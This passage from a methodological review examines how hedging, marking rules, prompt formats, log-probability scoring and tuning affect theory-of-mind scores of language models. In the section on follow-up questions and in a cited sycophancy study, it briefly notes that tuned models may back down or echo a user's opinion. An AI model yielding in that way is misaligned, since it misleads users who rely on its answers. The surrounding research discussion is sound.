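
A third reviewer attributed the low faux pas score to safety fine-tuning. Strachan similarly told IEEE Spectrum that measures to stop GPT-4 from making things up may also stop it from judging whether a character gave offense by accident.

The study can't show whether tuning made GPT-4 hedge, because it tested no base models. It compared tuned models with one another, and these also differed in size, training data and developer. Llama 2's chat version was also tuned, yet it never expressed doubt in the belief likelihood test, so tuning doesn't always make a model hedge. The experiments do show that a model's tendency to hedge can make the difference between a score well below the human level and a perfect one.

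### How to mark a hedge

A marker can treat a hedged answer as wrong, give it partial credit, accept it if it mentions the right possibility, or record the hedge separately. Strachan and colleagues tried two of these rules on the same answers. Under their main rule, they accepted only a clear "no" to questions such as whether the speaker had remembered something. Under a more lenient rule, they also accepted answers saying that the speaker might or might not have remembered.

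The lenient rule raised the GPT models' scores only marginally. Many of their answers apparently said only that the story was unclear, without presenting ignorance as a possibility. But rewording the question gave GPT-4 a perfect score. A lenient rule can't credit an inference that the model didn't write down, so a low score under that rule doesn't show that the model couldn't make the inference.

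Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, recorded hedges separately. Also in late 2023, they gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 an adult version of the faux pas test with six scored questions per story. The models had often listed several possible answers in pilot runs, so the researchers told them to give only the most likely one and to take the characters' perspective.

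GPT-4 earned 92 percent of the points in both English and German, compared with 95 percent for neurotypical adults in an earlier study. Holl-Etten and colleagues put GPT-4's score in the study by Strachan and colleagues at 60 percent. The prompt may account for much of the improvement, but the questions, the marking rules and possibly the version of GPT-4 also differed.

Even with these instructions, GPT-4 hedged with words such as "maybe" in about 36 percent of its English answers and 42 percent of its German ones. Marking all of these as wrong could have lowered its English score by about 30 points, to between 56 and 64 percent, depending on how many of the hedged answers were otherwise correct.

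Such a strict rule would often be unfair, because "she probably didn't know" expresses uncertainty but still answers the question. Counting words like "probably" shows how a model phrases its answers, but not how often it fails to reach a verdict. Holl-Etten and colleagues acknowledge that these expressions could reflect real uncertainty or just a style learned in training.

On another test, which asks why a character said something, GPT-4 hedged in roughly 30 percent of its answers, while people hedged in about 6 percent. GPT-4 did not always hedge more than the older GPT-3.5, which hedged in half of its answers when the researchers asked in German.

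### Do newer models still hedge?

Whether GPT-4's pattern persists in models from 2025 and 2026 is an open question. No one seems to have tested them with both wordings of the faux pas question and with stories in which the speaker does know. Related experiments offer some clues.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave several of the older tests to five setups of recent models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with and without its reasoning mode. The models answered nearly all the false-belief questions correctly, and on strange stories they lost points only for sarcasm and double bluffs. The study did not include a faux pas test.

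When these models missed the expected answer to a strange story, they tended to commit to a different explanation. In one story, a boy cleaning the kitchen spills flour everywhere, and his father comes in and says how clean everything is. Claude and Grok 3 mini considered sarcasm in their reasoning but concluded that the father hadn't noticed the mess. But questions about why someone said something call for an explanation, so they may not trigger the caution that GPT-4 showed on faux pas.

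A true-or-false item about whether Ama thought that Matthias believed Hannah liked him is closer to the faux pas question. Claude answered "no" after noting in its reasoning summary that the story doesn't reveal what Ama really thinks, whereas GPT-4 had typically noted the missing information without choosing an answer. One example can't establish a trend. Answering "no" whenever a story leaves out the information is also a response habit, and it would earn full marks on the faux pas test.

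High scores on SimpleToM aren't conclusive either. Saxena and colleagues cite results above 95 percent for frontier models on its awareness questions, but these ask whether a person is "likely to be aware", much like the wording that removed GPT-4's difficulty. The characters are also unaware by design, so the questions are as one-sided as those in the original faux pas test. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026) uses MentalLoom to examine which readings of ambiguous social events models favor and how certain they are, instead of comparing each answer with a fixed solution.

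### Credit after a second question

Some researchers ask a follow-up question before giving a final score. de Haan and colleagues gave two points for a correct answer with correct reasoning, and one point if the reasoning was close or the model changed its answer with a proper explanation.

In one item, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes". Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it reversed itself and explained that Jake had packed the toys himself, which earned it a point. The researchers took this as a sign that the model could solve the problem but didn't do so reliably.

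The follow-up may also have hinted that the answer was wrong. Claude began its second reply by agreeing that the user was right to question the first one, although the user had only asked for a reason. Under this rule, a model that readily backs down gets another chance, so it can score higher than an equally able model that keeps its first answer. If fine-tuning makes a model more agreeable, its score could rise for that reason alone.

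### Long answers and missing answers

A long reply can contain several answers. Holl-Etten and colleagues describe earlier research in which GPT-3.5 answered hinting questions with a list of hypotheses that often included the correct one. A marker who accepts the correct idea anywhere in the reply will give credit, but one who requires a single conclusion will not. Holl-Etten and colleagues also report that ChatGPT gave wordy answers in *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* (Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) and needed extra prompts to be precise.

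Researchers can avoid the problem by restricting the reply. A ToMBench prompt in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains an instruction to output only one letter. This makes the answer easy to extract but removes any hedging or visible reasoning. The score then measures how the model does under a forced choice, which may differ from how it would answer a user.

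A length limit can lower a model's score by cutting off a response before it reaches the correct answer. Suppose a base model answers in its first sentence, while its tuned version writes 600 tokens of reasoning before answering. Under the 512-token limit that Strachan and colleagues set for Llama 2, the tuned model's response would end before its answer appeared, and it would lose the mark.

Scores also depend on how researchers handle missing answers. Strachan and colleagues regenerated unusable Llama 2 replies, which were rare for the 70-billion-parameter model but so common for the two smaller versions that the researchers doubted the quality of those data. Holl-Etten and colleagues left out one of their ten faux pas stories because an unexplained error had caused systematic gaps in the responses. Scoring that story as zero would have lowered GPT-4's English score from 92 to 83 percent.

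For open questions, a longer answer scores higher only if it adds what the marker is looking for. In one strange story, Simon always lies and tells his brother Jim that a missing paddle is under the bed, and the respondent has to explain why Jim will look in the cupboard. An answer gets full credit if it explains that Jim knows Simon lies and infers the opposite of what he says. Strachan and colleagues gave only partial credit to an equally long answer that Jim can't trust Simon and must check both places, because it missed this inference. Their markers agreed on over 95 percent of all double-marked answers and on at least 88 percent of those for strange stories.

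Very short answers can lose points even if the respondent understood the story. In *CoMMET* (2026), a benchmark that combines text and images, some of the eight adult volunteers answered "why" questions too briefly, and others seemed to overthink them. The researchers therefore treat the human score as a reference point, not an upper limit. A model that gives longer explanations after tuning could outscore these volunteers without understanding people better.

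Automated marking may also bias scores, because a grader might reward length or fluency. *Large language models for autism* used GPT-4o to mark theory-of-mind answers from 21 people and compared its marks with those of four human experts. GPT-4o always returned its marks in the required format, but that doesn't show whether the marks were fair. Researchers could check for a preference for length by having it grade short and padded versions of the same answer.

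### Base models refuse too

Base models also refuse requests, so a refusal does not show that a model has been tuned. In one experiment, researchers gave three base models 100 harmful requests in a chat-like layout. The models refused 48 percent of the requests on average, compared with 90 percent for their chat versions. The researchers counted replies that opened with typical phrases such as "I cannot", so they may have missed some refusals.

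Base models may refuse harmful requests because recent pretraining data contain conversations with ChatGPT, or because developers have filtered the data for safety. But LLaMA 1, whose pretraining data predate ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were shorter and blunter than those of its chat version, and it often answered that it didn't understand or couldn't help. A base model continues text, so a refusal may simply be a likely continuation when the text presents an assistant with a harmful request.

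How often a base model refuses can depend heavily on the prompt. Pythia 12B, another base model, refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the two speakers. When the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, although in many cases it again claimed to be incapable of doing the task.

These rates don't apply to harmless questions about curtains or apple pie. But they do mean that a chat layout can change a base model's engagement rate before any tuning, so researchers need to count refusals in both the base and the tuned model. They also need to do this when they interpret the valid-response rates in the 2026 study by Kim, Street and colleagues.

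## Do tuned models still score higher when the answer format is held fixed?

When a 2026 study gave 41 models the same prompt, model size predicted accuracy on theory-of-mind tests, but tuning did not. In 2023, large tuned models had done much better than base models, which suggested that tuning might improve the ability itself, but researchers had usually given the two kinds of model different prompts.

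### Early comparisons

van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, compared four base models and seven tuned models with children. The 37 children aged 7 and 8 took Sally-Anne tests and strange stories. The 36 children aged 9 and 10 answered true-or-false questions about facts and beliefs in two longer stories. On average across the tests, no base model reached the children's level. The only models that approached or exceeded it were large tuned ones, with GPT-4 well ahead.

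Three of the four base models did beat the children on the first-order Sally-Anne test, where the children earned 45 percent of the points. That is low for their age, but the children had to type their answers, and two thirds of the points were for explaining them.

van Duijn and colleagues suggest that tuning rewards cooperative communication and so may strengthen a model's capacity to take another perspective into account. Their comparison can't separate this effect from others, because the models also differed in developer, training data and size, from 7 billion parameters to an estimated 340 billion or more. Only Falcon 7B took part in both a base and a tuned version, and there the tuned version failed every second-order belief question while the base version did not.

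The prompts differed too. Tuned models answered questions much like those the children were asked, while base models completed sentences such as "Sally will look for the ball in the". Before asking base models to explain an answer, the researchers inserted the correct one, because the models' own output often derailed. Tuned models had to explain their own answers, even when those were wrong. Base models also received two worked examples for the true-or-false questions.

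This help makes the base models' low scores more striking, but the researchers acknowledge that the format may still have hidden some of the models' knowledge. The format may also have hurt a tuned model. The tuned GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 did poorly on the Sally-Anne tests, although an earlier study had reported better results for GPT-3. Van Duijn and colleagues think this is probably because the earlier study used sentence completion, while theirs used open questions.

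In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey (2023) tested each model without help, with the instruction "Let's think step by step", with two worked examples, and with both. Each model was given 16 short stories about people's mental states, 20 times each. In one story, Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress, and her sister later puts them under the bed. The question is whether Sarah assumes they are under the dress. The table gives approximate scores without help, calculated from the reported differences.

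| Respondent | Training after pretraining | No help | Both kinds of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci-2 | Human demonstrations | 68% | No improvement |
| Davinci-3 | Demonstrations and human feedback | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Demonstrations, human feedback and chat optimization | 50% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | Human feedback, few details published | 79% | 100% |
| People | | 87% | |

The three models that improved had all learned from human feedback on their answers, a form of preference training. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey suggest that this training may have enabled them to use the help. But only one model, Davinci-2, had not had this training, and it was older than the others and may have differed in other ways. Davinci-2 had also been instruction-tuned, so the experiment included no base model.

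Some of the improvement came from a change in response habits. GPT-3.5-Turbo had scored low without help mainly because it often replied that the story didn't contain enough information, and the researchers marked this as wrong. Davinci-2 tended to give wrong answers confidently. Hedging can't explain the gains of Davinci-3 and GPT-4, which nearly always gave a definite answer. But their scores on stories they had failed rose even when the worked examples were about photographs and other situations without mental states, so the examples seem to have prompted step-by-step reasoning in general.

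### One prompt for 41 models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 20 base models and 21 tuned models the same passages, without instructions or chat markers. The models came from five families with public parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Pythia, which has only base models.

The test has 12 stories with 16 versions each, or 192 passages. One character puts an object in a start location, and another moves it to an end location. The first character is away during the move in half of the versions and present in the other half. The last sentence stops just before naming the location where this character either "thinks" the object is or "looks for" it. The versions also vary which location the passage mentions first and which it mentions last. Each location appears twice, so a model can't succeed by picking the one mentioned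 more often.

Trott and colleagues measured how probable each model found the two locations as the next word and calculated

log odds = log p(start) − log p(end)

A positive value means the model favors the start location, which is correct if the character was away during the move. If the character saw the move, the value should be negative.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. Accuracy averaged 56.4 percent and reached 74.5 percent at best, with the base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B scoring highest. The 613 human participants, who each completed one passage, scored 82.7 percent.

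A model can be sensitive to a character's knowledge and still have low accuracy. Suppose its log odds in favor of the start location are 3 when the character was away and 1 when the character was present. The model responds to the difference but prefers the start location both times, so it scores 50 percent. This may be why seven larger models, tested separately, were all sensitive even though their accuracy ranged from 57.8 percent for the tuned Mixtral 8x7B to 73.4 percent for the tuned Llama 3 70B.

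Both people and models also chose the start location more often after "thinks" than after "looks for". This may be because people often say someone "thinks" something when it is uncertain or false. The effect in people was near the middle of the models' range. If a test used only "thinks" and only characters who were away, this association would raise scores, as would any real tracking of beliefs.

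Trott and colleagues predicted each model's accuracy from its number of parameters, its amount of training text and whether it was tuned. Together these explained 44 percent of the variation. Accuracy was about eight points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither tuning nor the amount of training text had a statistically significant effect.

### Did tuning make no difference?

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a useful one. Trott and colleagues report neither the estimated effect of tuning nor a confidence interval, so the estimate could have been close to zero, or several points with a wide margin of error.

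Before any adjustment, the tuned models scored higher on the shared prompt, averaging 59.4 percent. The average for all 41 models was 56.4 percent, so the base models must have averaged about 53 percent. Part of this six-point gap may come from the choice of models. Pythia, for instance, contributed only base models. The regression adjusted for size and amount of training, but not necessarily for other differences between model families.

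An invented figure helps to show how large an effect the regression could have missed. Suppose that accuracy still varied with a standard deviation of 7 points after the adjustments. The standard error for a comparison of 20 base models with 21 tuned ones would then be roughly

7 × √(1/20 + 1/21) ≈ 2.2 points

The 95 percent confidence interval would extend more than four points in each direction, so the regression would usually fail to detect a true improvement of three points. Comparing each tuned model with its own base version would be more precise, because the two share their size and most of their training. But even a precise average near zero could result from gains in some model families and losses in others. Showing that tuning has no effect large enough to matter would require an equivalence test.

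Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, compared five Llama and Mistral base models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, with their tuned versions. All the models received the same plain text, with a story, a question, two options and the word "Answer:". The score was the probability of the correct letter divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B".

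| Test | Base models' average scores | Change after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in a story | 0.54 to 0.66 | +0.05 to +0.29 |
| Hints | 0.40 to 0.51 | 0.00 to +0.17 |
| Irony | 0.47 to 0.62 | −0.02 to +0.05 |
| Behavior of people unaware of a problem | 0.29 to 0.46 | −0.12 to +0.02 |
| Behavior of people misled by a seller or provider | 0.36 to 0.54 | −0.16 to −0.05 |

Aoshima and Akiyama conclude that tuning improved reading comprehension but tended to reduce accuracy on harder theory-of-mind tasks. The questions about behavior come from SimpleToM, where many models correctly identify what a character doesn't know but fail to use this when predicting what the character will do.

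The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the tuned models chose the wrong option more often. If a base model assigns the correct letter a 40 percent probability and its tuned version assigns it 25 percent, both rank the wrong letter higher, but the tuned version gets a lower score. Tuning can make probabilities much more lopsided. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995. The model solved math problems about as often when the researchers forced it to start with less likely tokens.

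This kind of sharpening would raise average scores that were above one half and lower those below it. Outside the hinting test, 18 of the 20 averages followed this pattern. On the hinting test, however, four averages rose from below one half to above it, so tuning must also have changed some of the models' preferences. Reporting the share of correct choices alongside the probabilities would help separate sharpening from changes in preference.

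### One story in three formats

Sentence completion may put tuned models at a disadvantage because they were trained to reply to requests. Trott and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with the 21 tuned models.

In one of their stories, David puts wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David then comes home and wants to serve it. The researchers show three ways to present this item, and in each they compare the probabilities of "garage" and "fridge" as the next word.

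| Format | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain completion | The story, followed by "David thinks the wine is in the" |
| Completion in a chat template | A marker that opens the user's turn, the story and the unfinished sentence, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn |
| Question in a chat template | A marker that opens the user's turn, the story and "Where does David think the wine is?", then a marker that opens the assistant's turn and "David thinks the wine is in the" |

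The tuned models averaged 62 percent with the chat question and 59.4 percent with the plain completion, a small but statistically significant difference. The best models did not improve with the chat question, and the highest score came from the plain completion. An unfamiliar prompt therefore doesn't explain why these models did worse than people.

The experiment doesn't show whether the chat markers or the question caused the small improvement, because Trott and colleagues don't report a separate average for the completion in a chat template. In the question format, they also wrote the beginning of the reply, so a model couldn't refuse, hedge or reason before it answered.

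### Why no single prompt is fair

The same prompt will usually suit one kind of model better. For example, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B wrote gibberish when given chat markers. A low score then would be weak evidence of what the model could infer.

The alternative is to give each model the prompt format that suits its training. The researchers did this with Qwen3, using questions about introspection. They found the word "experience" in 15 percent of the base model's replies and 35 percent of the tuned model's. But they point out that this comparison mixes the effect of training with that of the chat template. The comparison by van Duijn and colleagues also mixes the two effects.

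Separating the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of answer format requires testing both tuned and untuned models in both formats. The table shows an invented example next to the averages from Trott and colleagues.

| Format | Base, invented | Tuned, invented | Base, Trott and colleagues | Tuned, Trott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain completion | 60% | 60% | About 53% | 59.4% |
| Question | 45% | 68% | Not tested | 62% |

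In the invented example, tuning appears to raise the score by 8 points when each model gets its native prompt, by 23 points when both get the question, and not at all when both get the completion. All three figures are correct, but they need to be read together. Switching from the completion to the question lowers the base model's score by 15 points and raises the tuned model's by 8, so tuning has mainly changed how well the model answers questions.

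Trott and colleagues tested three of the four combinations, leaving out base models with the question. Their tuned models scored 2.6 points higher with the question than without it. Base models might have improved too if the question simply makes the task clearer, in which case the gain would have nothing to do with tuning. If base models did worse with the question, that would suggest that tuning had taught the models to handle it.

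A fair test of a base model would pose the question in a form the model can continue. *Steering grids* proposes giving the model several worked examples in a matching question-and-answer format. Hu and Frank found that demanding formats lower smaller models' scores more, so researchers would need to measure the format's effect on each model instead of subtracting the same amount from every score.

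Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, noticed that a single space after the prompt's final colon often made several base models stop without answering, while tuned models handled it well.

Researchers can also hold part of the prompt fixed. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) had to reword its questions for a base model. It gave the tuned model the same new wording but kept that model's chat template, so the prompts still differed in template. The paper found that tuning left the retrieval of answers to knowledge questions essentially unchanged but amplified the components that carry a user's stated opinion.

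*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a stricter method. The researchers kept the prompt the same and changed the parameters in steps from the base model's values to the tuned model's, so any change in behavior must come from the parameters. But the comparison is still unfair if the prompt suits one of the two models better.

### Why token probabilities and written answers disagree

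Log-probability scoring doesn't require the model to write an answer, but it may not avoid the problem, because the answer to which a model assigns a high probability can differ from the one it generates when prompted.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate this with the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can measure directly whether the model assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" as the next word. Or the researcher can ask the model which word is most likely to come next and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as answers. If the model's answers perfectly reflected its next-word predictions, both methods would give the same probabilities.

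Hu and Levy tested six models both by measuring the probabilities they assigned to text and by prompting them for answers. Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results, and the two methods agreed less the further the task and prompt departed from predicting the next word. They conclude that a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, and they suggest treating sentence probabilities as a measure of a model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. However, they tested knowledge of language, not theory of mind, and they included no chat models because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for those.

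Chat models often produce an opener such as "Sure" as the first token instead of an option letter. Log-probability scoring uses the most probable option letter at that position, which may differ from the letter the model later gives as its answer.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the most probable option letter differed from the written answer in six tuned models. The two differed on up to 66 percent of survey questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, partly because it often refused to answer, and on as few as 13 percent for the largest. Telling the models to start with a single letter usually reduced the mismatch but did not eliminate it.

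The scoring method can raise or lower a model's score. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, the smallest Llama 2 model got 41.0 percent right when its written answers were scored and 34.9 percent when only the first token was. But it refused all the questions about moral scenarios, so its written score there was zero, while its first-token score was above zero.

Worked examples can introduce their own bias. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question whose answer was C, the largest Llama 2 model favored C as its first token about 85 percent of the time, though its written answers were spread much more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) similarly found that tuned models' written answers were more robust to prompt changes than their first-token probabilities. The scoring method therefore creates the same dilemma as the prompt, because direct probabilities often reveal more of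 a base model's knowledge, while written answers better reflect what a tuned model does.

The two scoring methods still give different results in newer models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that on one cybersecurity benchmark, Gemma 4 scored higher than Qwen3.6 by log-probability (86.6 percent to 59.2 percent) but lower when the models wrote out their answers (45.7 percent to 85.9 percent).

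No standard correction would work for all models. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the gap between the two methods was 56 points for a Qwen model, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. The Qwen gap was large because the chat template was incompatible with the position at which the researchers read the probabilities.

The result also depends on which text's probabilities are measured. Bondielli and colleagues turned the options of nearly 89,000 multiple-choice questions into full statements and checked which statement each of 95 models found most probable. Tuning had little effect on accuracy measured this way. When the models answered the original questions, tuned models did well at smaller sizes than base models did. In a separate check of 51 models, with the same prompt for base and tuned models, measuring the probability of each option after the question gave trends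 much like those for written answers.

Bondielli and colleagues take this to mean that tuning mainly improves how models turn their existing preferences into answers. Trott and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because sentence completion involves neither a question nor a list of options. Aoshima and Akiyama also used log-probabilities, but their models had to read a question and choose a letter, so their method is closer to ordinary prompting.

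This interpretation has not been tested on mental states, and the statement method may be too crude to detect some improvements. The two most probable statements usually had nearly the same score, so small differences in wording could decide which ranked first. Finding no change with this method is therefore weak evidence that tuning left a model's knowledge the same.

### Do the results carry over to frontier models?

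Trott and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters in the main experiment and up to 72 billion in the additional test. They left out the strongest closed models and limited their conclusions to the models they tested. They consider it plausible that the closed models would score higher, so current models may be able to exceed the best score in the study, 74.5 percent.

The link between size and accuracy may not hold for frontier models. The larger models in the additional test did no better than OLMo 2 13B. Many frontier models also reason at length before answering, whereas Trott and colleagues measured the next word immediately after the story. If tuning has taught a model to reason through a character's beliefs before answering, this method would miss much of the benefit.

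Outside researchers would find it hard to repeat the experiment on closed models because they generally have no access to the base versions, and often none to the token probabilities. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* had to leave GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 out of its comparison of scoring methods for this reason. The developers have the base and tuned versions and all the probabilities, so they could test each model in both formats and score the written answers as well.

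## When a base model fails, does it lack the ability or only the cue?

A base model that gives a wrong answer about someone's belief may be unable to work out the right one, or the prompt may not have made the task clear. Researchers can try to tell these cases apart by elicitation, using prompts, examples or hints to bring out an ability the model may already have. Steele, Wen and Han did this in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* (2026) with questions that base models nearly always got wrong, and concluded that the models already had the ability.

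### A belief about a belief

The questions ask what one character thinks another believes. In a simplified example, Anna believes that a cup is blue, but it is really red, and Ben knows the truth. The model has to say what color Ben thinks Anna believes the cup is, and the right answer is blue.

Both colors appear in the text, so a model can't succeed by copying the only color mentioned. The order of the sentences is random, so a model that always repeats the last color gets about half of the answers right. Steele and colleagues also measured how much accuracy depended on the order, because a model that guesses by position can still get a respectable average. The tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 88 percent on the first set of stories, but only 57 to 65 percent on a second set, about an object that someone moves, where the measurement showed that it mostly chose by position. The tuned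 version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 97 percent on the second set, almost regardless of order.

Base models failed the first set at every size tested, up to 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9 percent as a base model and 94 percent after tuning. The base model scored well below the 50 percent expected from guessing because it usually gave the cup's real color. It could therefore tell which color was real but didn't answer from the characters' point of view.

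### How much of the jump comes from the format?

The base model received plain text to complete, but the tuned model almost certainly got its 94 percent in a chat format. In a later experiment on the same tuned model, Steele and colleagues found that its answers to second-order questions were near chance in plain completion and at ceiling in chat. They also say they had measured the larger models in chat. The prompts they released can't confirm which format the tuned model received, because the dataset, *mental spaces*, contains only completion prompts and, according to its description, these are not the exact data behind the published figures.

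| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain completion | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9% | No figure |
| Tuned | Near chance, so about 50% | 94% |

The 85-point jump therefore combines the effects of tuning and format. With plain completion for both versions, tuning raises the score by roughly 40 points, and switching the tuned model to chat format adds about 45 more. These estimates are rough because "near chance" is not an exact figure and the later experiment may have used different items.

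Even the first 40 points of improvement are not clear evidence that the model understands nested beliefs better. A model that moves from 9 to 50 percent has lost its habit of nearly always giving the real color, but it still can't reliably pick the right answer. Both versions fail in plain completion.

Steele and colleagues argue that the jump rules out a flaw in the test items, because tuning would not affect a problem with copying or format. This reasoning holds for a flaw that affects both versions equally, but not for a format that changes along with the model. They acknowledge elsewhere that the jump alone doesn't explain why the tuned model does better.

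The tuned model's failure in plain completion supports their main conclusion in another way. Its chat score shows that it can answer the questions, yet it fails when they are presented as plain completion. So a base model's failure in that format is poor evidence that it lacks the ability.

### What the scaffold supplies

The researchers first added solved examples to the prompt, but this barely helped. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 11 percent, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 37 percent, with answers that depended on the order of the sentences.

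With a scaffold, a prompt that walks through the reasoning and names the nested structure of the question, both base models got every answer right, whatever the order. A simpler scaffold gave only two steps, first what Anna believes and then how Ben sees her belief, with no rule for choosing the answer. With it, the models scored 99 and 100 percent.

Steele and colleagues conclude that the original failure was an "elicitation gap, not absent capacity". They reason that a prompt can't bring a model to a perfect score unless the model already represents what it needs. A base model given suitable cues also scored 96 percent when the text explicitly stated what one character thought another believed. On this view, the base model can represent and report a nested belief, but an ordinary completion prompt doesn't lead it to combine the facts needed to infer one.

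The scores show that these models can use the information in the story. It is less clear that they can work out a nested belief, because the scaffold may do the difficult part. Someone who can multiply single digits but has never learned long multiplication could also get every answer right from a worksheet that sets out each step. We might say this person had the component skills but not the skill of combining them. Similarly, breaking a question about what Ben thinks Anna believes into two steps is arguably most of what makes the question second-order.

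The test items make this worry more serious. Ben knows what Anna believes, so a model that reports Anna's belief without accounting for Ben also answers "blue". Once the scaffold directs the model to Anna's belief, the second step requires no change to the answer.

The right answer is also always the color that the cup isn't, so a scaffold that only steered the model away from the real color would still produce a perfect score. A stricter test would use three colors. For example, the cup could be red, while Anna believes it is blue but tells Ben she thinks it's green. The answer to the second-order question would be green, and neither shortcut would work. The researchers used three-color deception stories to study the internals of the 14-billion-parameter base model, but the scaffold scores appear to come from the two-color test.

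The scaffold results establish that the base models have the capacity to answer these items, if "capacity" means reaching the right answer with step-by-step guidance. The models haven't shown that they can recognize that a question needs two steps and carry them out, which is another meaning of the word. Steele and colleagues note that they didn't test whether base models can combine the steps without any scaffold.

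### When examples teach a shortcut

Help can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. Steele and colleagues found an example when they gave two simpler tasks to a base model with 3 billion parameters.

In the first task, a character sees one of two people paint an object, and the model has to infer what color the character believes it is. The 3-billion-parameter model was unreliable without examples. With four solved examples, it scored 87 percent, and the order of events no longer mattered. The examples seem to have brought out an ability the model already had.

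In the second task, the text states both a character's belief and the real color, and the model must give whichever the question asks for. Four examples raised the 7-billion-parameter base model's accuracy to 95 percent. Given the same examples, the smaller model came to rely on sentence order, and its accuracy on the belief question fell.

A researcher who always put the sentences in the same order might have mistaken this strategy for an improvement, so varying the order is as important after elicitation as before it.

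Steele and colleagues think the first skill is present but hidden in the smaller model, and the second is absent. The evidence that the second skill is absent is weaker, because another prompt might work where four examples failed. Examples also failed on the second-order questions, but the researchers attributed that failure to elicitation because a scaffold later worked.

### A single verb as a cue

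Even one word can work as a cue. Trott and colleagues used 192 passages that end with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or a phrase about where David looks for it. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave the same passages to 17 models, including several sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining.

| OLMo 2 base model | Final verb | Correct when the character missed the move | Correct when the character saw it | Average |
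|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Action | 4% | 100% | 52% |
| 7B | "Thinks" | 56% | 69% | 63% |
| 13B | Action | 54% | 90% | 72% |
| 13B | "Thinks" | 94% | 19% | 56% |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, using "thinks" instead of an action verb mostly shifted the criterion toward choosing the old location. The model chose the old location more often when the character missed the move (a hit), but also when she saw it (a false alarm), and d′ fell from about 1.4 with the action verb to about 0.7 with "thinks". A researcher who used only false-belief stories would miss the false alarms and conclude that "thinks" had brought out a strong ability. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, which almost always chose the new location after an action verb, "thinks" did help the model tell the two kinds of stories apart.

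Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found a further sign that the verb triggers a habit. When they replaced the character in the last sentence with the one who had moved the object, and therefore knew where it was, the 13-billion-parameter model still favored the old location after "thinks". The model was good at reporting where the object started and ended up, but it tended to name the wrong character when asked who had first put it there.

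Both groups also tested OLMo 2 at later stages of its training, always with plain completion and log-probability scoring, so a change of format can't explain the differences. Rivière and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed stable after "thinks" but improved markedly on false-belief stories with an action verb. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that, across their 17 models, instruction tuning partly made up for the missing verb.

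These results could mean that tuning makes a model less dependent on a cue, or that it strengthens a general tendency to choose the old location. If it strengthens that tendency, it should also lower accuracy when the character saw the move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that post-training had little effect on most OLMo 2 models in this condition, which favors the first explanation, but it clearly lowered the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter model.

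### What can a probe show?

Researchers can also look for the ability inside the model. As a model processes a story, it computes numbers, called activations, at every word. Researchers can train a probe, the kind of classifier that Laubrock used, to predict from these numbers where Sally believes the chocolate is. If the probe succeeds on stories it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information that correlates with Sally's belief.

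*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained such probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information from one word to another. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the probes could read the protagonist's belief and the real state of the world separately. Changing the activations along the directions the probes found altered the model's performance on theory-of-mind tasks.

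The second finding matters because, as with Laubrock's probes, a model may not use everything that a probe can read. Steele and colleagues found that in the tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the word for a color could tell perfectly whether the word came from a statement about belief or one about reality. They then identified the part of the activations at that word that controls which color the model names. Changing this part affected answers about reality nearly as much as answers about belief, so it did not use the distinction that the probe could read there.

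### What can an activation swap show?

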